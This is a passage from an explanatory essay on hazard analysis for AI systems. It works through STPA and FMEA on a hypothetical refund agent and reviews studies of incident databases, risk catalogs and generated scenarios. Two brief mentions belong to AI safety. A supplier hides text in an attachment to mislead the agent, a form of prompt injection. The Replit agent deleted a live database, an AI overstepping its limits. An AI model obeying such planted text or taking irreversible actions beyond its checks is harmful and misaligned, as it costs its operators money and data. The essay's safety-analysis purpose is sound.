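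The last step is to find causal scenarios, which explain how an unsafe command could come about. Suppose the agent approves a claim on Monday morning. The supplier has not received the money by the afternoon, so it sends the claim again. The ledger will not show the first refund until Tuesday, so the agent finds no earlier payment and approves the claim a second time. The company pays twice even though the supplier is honest, the ledger updates on schedule and the agent reads it correctly.

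The same double payment could happen in other ways. The supplier might use its own invoice number in one claim and the marketplace's number in the next. A dishonest supplier could use text hidden in an attachment to tell the agent that the first payment had failed. Or the agent might approve the claim only once, but the payment software might send the money again after getting no reply from the bank. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to look separately for cases like this last one, where the command is right but something goes wrong in carrying it out.

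The same questions apply to people. The manager might fail to suspend the agent because the Friday total looks normal. That could happen if the payments the agent wrongly refused added up to about as much as the ones it made twice.

With these scenarios, the company could have the agent's approvals appear in the ledger at once, make the payment software reject a second refund for the same charge, and send the manager a daily list of repeated claims. It could do this before any incident occurred. But somebody had to know that the ledger updates overnight, which a bookkeeper would know but a consultant working from the diagram might not. Leveson and Thomas write that STPA can identify "unknown unknowns" early. Here it would do so by combining facts that different employees already knew.

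### Starting from the parts

An older method, failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), starts from the components. The analyst lists the ways each part could fail and scores each failure for how severe its effect would be, how likely it is and how hard it would be to detect. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) explains that multiplying the three scores gives a "risk priority number", and that a higher number means a higher risk. With scores from 1 to 10, a ledger that goes offline might get 4 × 3 × 1 = 12, where the 1 is for detection because everybody would notice at once. An agent that misreads amounts might get 5 × 4 × 7 = 140, so the company would deal with that first.

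Monday's double refund might not be on the list, because no part failed. A presentation from INCOSE, a professional body for systems engineers, describes such cases as "unsafe but not unreliable". A good FMEA analyst could still find the double refund by treating a ledger that is a day out of date as a kind of failure, but the method does little to prompt that idea when the ledger is working as intended.

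The scores can also be misleading. A failure with a severity of 10, a likelihood of 1 and a detection score of 4 gets 40 points, and so does one with a severity of 2, a likelihood of 5 and the same detection score. A company would probably not want to give equal priority to a rare error that empties its bank account and a common one that costs it a few pounds. But FMEA at least ranks failures, whereas STPA does not try to estimate how likely anything is.

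Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison, STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found, plus many more, at much lower cost. They are promoting their own method, and independent evidence supports only part of their claim. In *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016), 21 students in Stuttgart looked for software safety requirements using STPA, FMEA or fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an accident to the failures that could cause it. STPA was the most thorough and took the longest. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), which builds on STPA, also calls it labour-intensive. Professionals might be faster than students, but a company should still expect to spend more time finding the extra scenarios.

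### Trials on AI systems

Most trials of STPA on machine learning have recorded the hazards that analysts found, without checking whether those hazards later caused harm. For *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), the lead author carried out three STPAs and three FMEAs on the development of text-to-image models. Each took 10 to 12 hours, which most companies could spare. The FMEAs produced lists of failure modes with priority numbers, and the STPAs produced lists of unsafe commands with matching safety requirements. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes an expanded version of STPA that also covers how developers build and train a model. The expanded version found hazards that ordinary STPA missed, but it took longer and was more complicated.

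*From Silos to Systems* (2024) adapted STPA into a guideline for AI, using three real cases and a pilot with graduate students. It concluded that the method's concepts apply readily to AI systems. But a method that is easy to apply can still miss an important hazard. Counting the hazards it finds also doesn't show whether a longer list contains more real dangers or more that will never happen.

Some analysts now use AI to help with hazard analysis, and *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool of this kind. Most of the hazards it found are ordinary office failures, such as the tool emailing a report before anyone has resolved its errors, or somebody tampering with the description of a system to steer the analysis.

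One trial at Google produced evidence about real incidents, although it dealt with the reliability of a service and not with AI. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) reports that two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects whose discovery at the outset "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". This is better evidence than a count of hazards, but it is a judgement about the past and risks hindsight bias. A full test would also count the defects that never led to an incident.

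### What developers warn about

Developers who publish AI models on the Hugging Face platform can describe them in a "model card", which may include a section on risks. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, compared these warnings with the harms in the AI Incident Database. They collected 461,181 cards in July 2024, of which 64,116 had a section on risks. Most of those sections were empty templates. Only 9,668 cards had substantive risk sections, which together contained 37,401 mentions of risks.

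The researchers used the language model GPT-4o to sort these mentions into seven categories, and did the same with the 869 incidents in the database by January 2025.

| Category | Share of developers' warnings | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | 27% |
| System failures and limitations | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 22% |
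| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 4% |
| Overreliance on AI and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 2% |

Published risk frameworks and incident records differ most on malicious use, which makes up 17% of the 967 risks in a collection of frameworks but a smaller share of incidents. Social, economic and environmental harm makes up 18% of the risks but only 4% of incidents. Rao and colleagues do not think this emphasis is misplaced, since such harms develop slowly and seldom make the news.

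The comparison does not show whether developers can predict harm. Many of the incidents happened before the developers wrote their cards, and the researchers did not match each model's warnings with harm from that model. Language models make up 62% of the models on Hugging Face, while the incidents also involve cars and warehouse robots. In addition, 96% of the risk sections were exact duplicates, so a few popular cards could account for much of the developers' column. Rao and colleagues also had cards from October 2022, and could have run a fairer test by checking them against later incidents involving the same models.

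The examples are more instructive than the percentages. The card for one text-to-video model included the warning that it "outputs realistic faces". Fraudsters have used deepfake videos to cheat immigrants in Canada out of thousands of dollars. The warning was accurate, but it covered so many possible harms that it gave nobody a reason to prepare for this kind of fraud.

### When an old incident applies to a new product

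The marketplace could also search incident databases for incidents that might happen with its refund agent. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) presents a tool to help with this. A user describes a product, and the tool ranks 2,034 incidents from the AIAAIC repository by how relevant they seem. It checks whether the product and the incident share features such as the type of technology, the field of use and the scale of operation, and compares the wording of their descriptions.

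To test the tool, Tang and colleagues had GPT-4o compare its suggestions with those of a simpler search based on wording alone. GPT-4o chose the tool's suggestion in 212 of 246 pairs. For an email marketing product, the tool suggested a case in which researchers had used ChatGPT to write convincing phishing emails, while the simpler search suggested one in which Amazon's Alexa had proposed a dangerous physical challenge. For products added in the following 20 months, GPT-4o chose the tool's suggestion in 128 of 150 pairs.

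These results are less independent than they look, because GPT-4o had also rated the 50,000 pairs of products and incidents that the researchers used to train and check the tool. The tool may partly have learned to produce what GPT-4o rates highly. One of the researchers judged 50 of the comparisons and matched GPT-4o's ratings on 86% of them, which is some reassurance.

Tang and colleagues also asked 21 people with experience of AI to assess a product's risks with the tool. To judge whether a case applied to their product, participants considered whether the technology was similar, but also who might be harmed, which country's laws applied, what safeguards the product already had and whether the failure could happen in the same way. One pointed out that a case about using data without consent would not apply to a company that had obtained consent. Participants rated their risk plans higher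 on all 11 measures after using the tool. But there was no control group, and people who have just spent an hour or two on a plan may think better of it anyway. Nobody followed the products to see whether any of the suggested harms occurred, either in this study or in the work on *RiskRAG* (2025), an earlier tool that helped its users identify more risks.

The researchers then added 13 features based on what participants had said and retrained the tool. A match in technology or field of use now counted more than twice as much as a match in how the failure happened. These weights reflect GPT-4o's ratings, and there is no evidence that they reflect which incidents recur. One of the best precedents for the refund agent may be the Replit agent's deletion of a live database. That incident didn't involve payments, but the agent's commands also took effect before anyone could check them.

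### Writing accidents that have not happened

*Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues, 2026) describes software that uses language models to invent accident scenarios. The study used 9,964 reports from NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, with 1,993 set aside for testing. A user chooses an outcome, such as a crew taking evasive action, and the software produces a list of contributing factors and a story that connects them.

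They judged how realistic a scenario was by comparing it with the most similar report in the test set. Suppose a scenario involves night, icing, a climb and a communication breakdown, and a report involves night, icing, an approach and a communication breakdown. Three of the five distinct factors appear in both, so the distance between them is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. The best version of the software had an average distance of 0.54. It did better than choosing factors at random, but not significantly better or worse than older methods that produce no story. About 13% of its scenarios were invalid, for example because they had the wrong outcome. A second version, which took its factors from one of the older methods, avoided this problem.

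A low distance means that a scenario resembles something that pilots have already survived and reported. An accident unlike any before it would score badly even if it happened the following week. Mascia and colleagues accept this, and use "novel" to mean a new combination of known factors. Their plausibility score is also limited, because it depends only on whether a combination has occurred before, so one that has happened once counts as much as one that happens every day.

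They also left out the details of any second aircraft, to keep the instructions short and because few reports involve one. The software's lists of factors therefore could not properly describe a collision like the one at Washington in 2025. An analyst could still use the software to get ideas, as long as nobody assumed that collisions were unlikely because they were missing from its lists.

### Failures of imagination and lists that are too long

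The AI Incident Database's *Representation and Imagination for Preventing AI Harms* separates failures of representation, which a more varied team might have foreseen, from failures of imagination, which no team would have foreseen. In one failure of representation, software for checking passport photographs wrongly reported that Asian people's eyes were closed. A team with more Asian members might have discovered this by trying the software on themselves. For failures of imagination, the essay proposes using the database to ensure that the harms "can only happen once".

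A hazard can persist even after people have recognised it and tried to fix it. Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses after a software update meant to prevent it. People can also blame a failure of imagination when the real problem was that nobody acted. Uber's staff had foreseen that a pedestrian might step into the road, and had built a dummy for that scenario.

STPA reduces the need for imagination by making an analyst consider every command in turn, but the analyst still has to think of the situations. It helps to describe these at the right level of detail. Rao and colleagues mention a warehouse robot that burst a can of bear spray and injured workers. Hardly anyone would have listed bear spray as a hazard, but somebody could have asked what would happen if the robot damaged a pressurised container, which would have covered it.

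STPA can produce a great many scenarios. If the refund system has 10 commands, and each can be unsafe in four ways, in three situations and for five reasons, the company has 600 to deal with. It cannot drop the unlikely ones, because STPA is a worst-case method, as *RL-STPA* (2026) notes. Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking scenarios by the loss they lead to, but most of the 600 would lead to the same kind of loss, a financial one. They also doubt that failure probabilities mean much for software and people, because neither fails at random the way worn parts do.

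In *The Missing Variable*, Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025) found that work recommending STPA for AI concentrates on identifying hazards and does not explain how to evaluate the risk. They propose multiplying the usual risk estimate, based on likelihood and consequences, by a number between 0 and 2. The number would be below 1 if the AI system, its operators and the organisation worked well together, and above 1 if they did not. They illustrate the idea with a system for refuelling ships with liquid hydrogen, but have no tested way of measuring the number. If one assessor chose 0.7 and another 1.4, the second would rate the same system twice as risky.

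The marketplace has simpler ways to shorten its list. It can look for safeguards that deal with many scenarios at once. For example, payment software that rejects a second refund for the same charge will block the duplicate whether it came from a slow ledger, a repeated payment or a false attachment. The marketplace can also check how common the dangerous situations are before it switches the agent on. Its old emails would show how often suppliers send the same claim twice in a day, and the problem is much more urgent if that happens with 300 claims in 10,000 than with two. The figure would be only a starting point, because suppliers may behave differently once they know that software handles their claims.

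### Anticipating harm or recovering from it

Some people doubt that organisations should put so much effort into foresight, however good the method. The British academic David Collingridge described the underlying difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive. The marketplace can alter the agent's permissions in an afternoon before the launch. A year later the clerk has left, suppliers expect their money the same day, and other software relies on the agent's decisions. Collingridge advised people to prefer technologies that they can correct or abandon cheaply if the choice turns out to be wrong, rather than try to predict everything.

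The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky went further in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He argued that most of the dangers people worry about never materialise, and that money spent on preventing them can't be used against the ones nobody predicted. He favoured resilience, the ability to cope with harm and learn from it. In his view, people find out what is safe largely by trying things, and a rule against trying anything until it is proved safe would also keep out improvements. He accepted that anticipation makes sense when a danger is likely and well understood.

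Advocates of precaution reply that trial and error works only if people can try again, and some harms make that impossible. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that where damage to the environment may be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Some researchers think advanced AI could cause harm of this kind. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) uses STPA to study how people might lose control of it, and few would want to wait for a record of such accidents before acting. Wildavsky's supporters can answer that precaution can also cause irreversible harm, as when a patient dies while a hospital delays a useful warning system. People can also imagine a catastrophe for almost any technology, so the precautionary principle needs some threshold of plausibility, and its advocates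 disagree about where to set it.

For most organisations, the choice depends on how easily they can undo a mistake. If the marketplace caps refunds at a modest amount and holds each one for a day before paying, most errors will be cheap, and working through 600 scenarios would be excessive. If it also lets the agent close suppliers' accounts, a wrong decision could put a small firm out of business, so the marketplace should do much more of the analysis first.

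Resilience requires people to notice errors, and hospitals used Epic's sepsis model for years without noticing most of the cases it missed. The errors also have to be few enough to handle, and a fault in a widely used model may cause too many. A company that plans to learn from its mistakes therefore has to prepare with logs, a way to stop the agent and someone who checks its decisions often. The marketplace manager would need something better than the Friday report.
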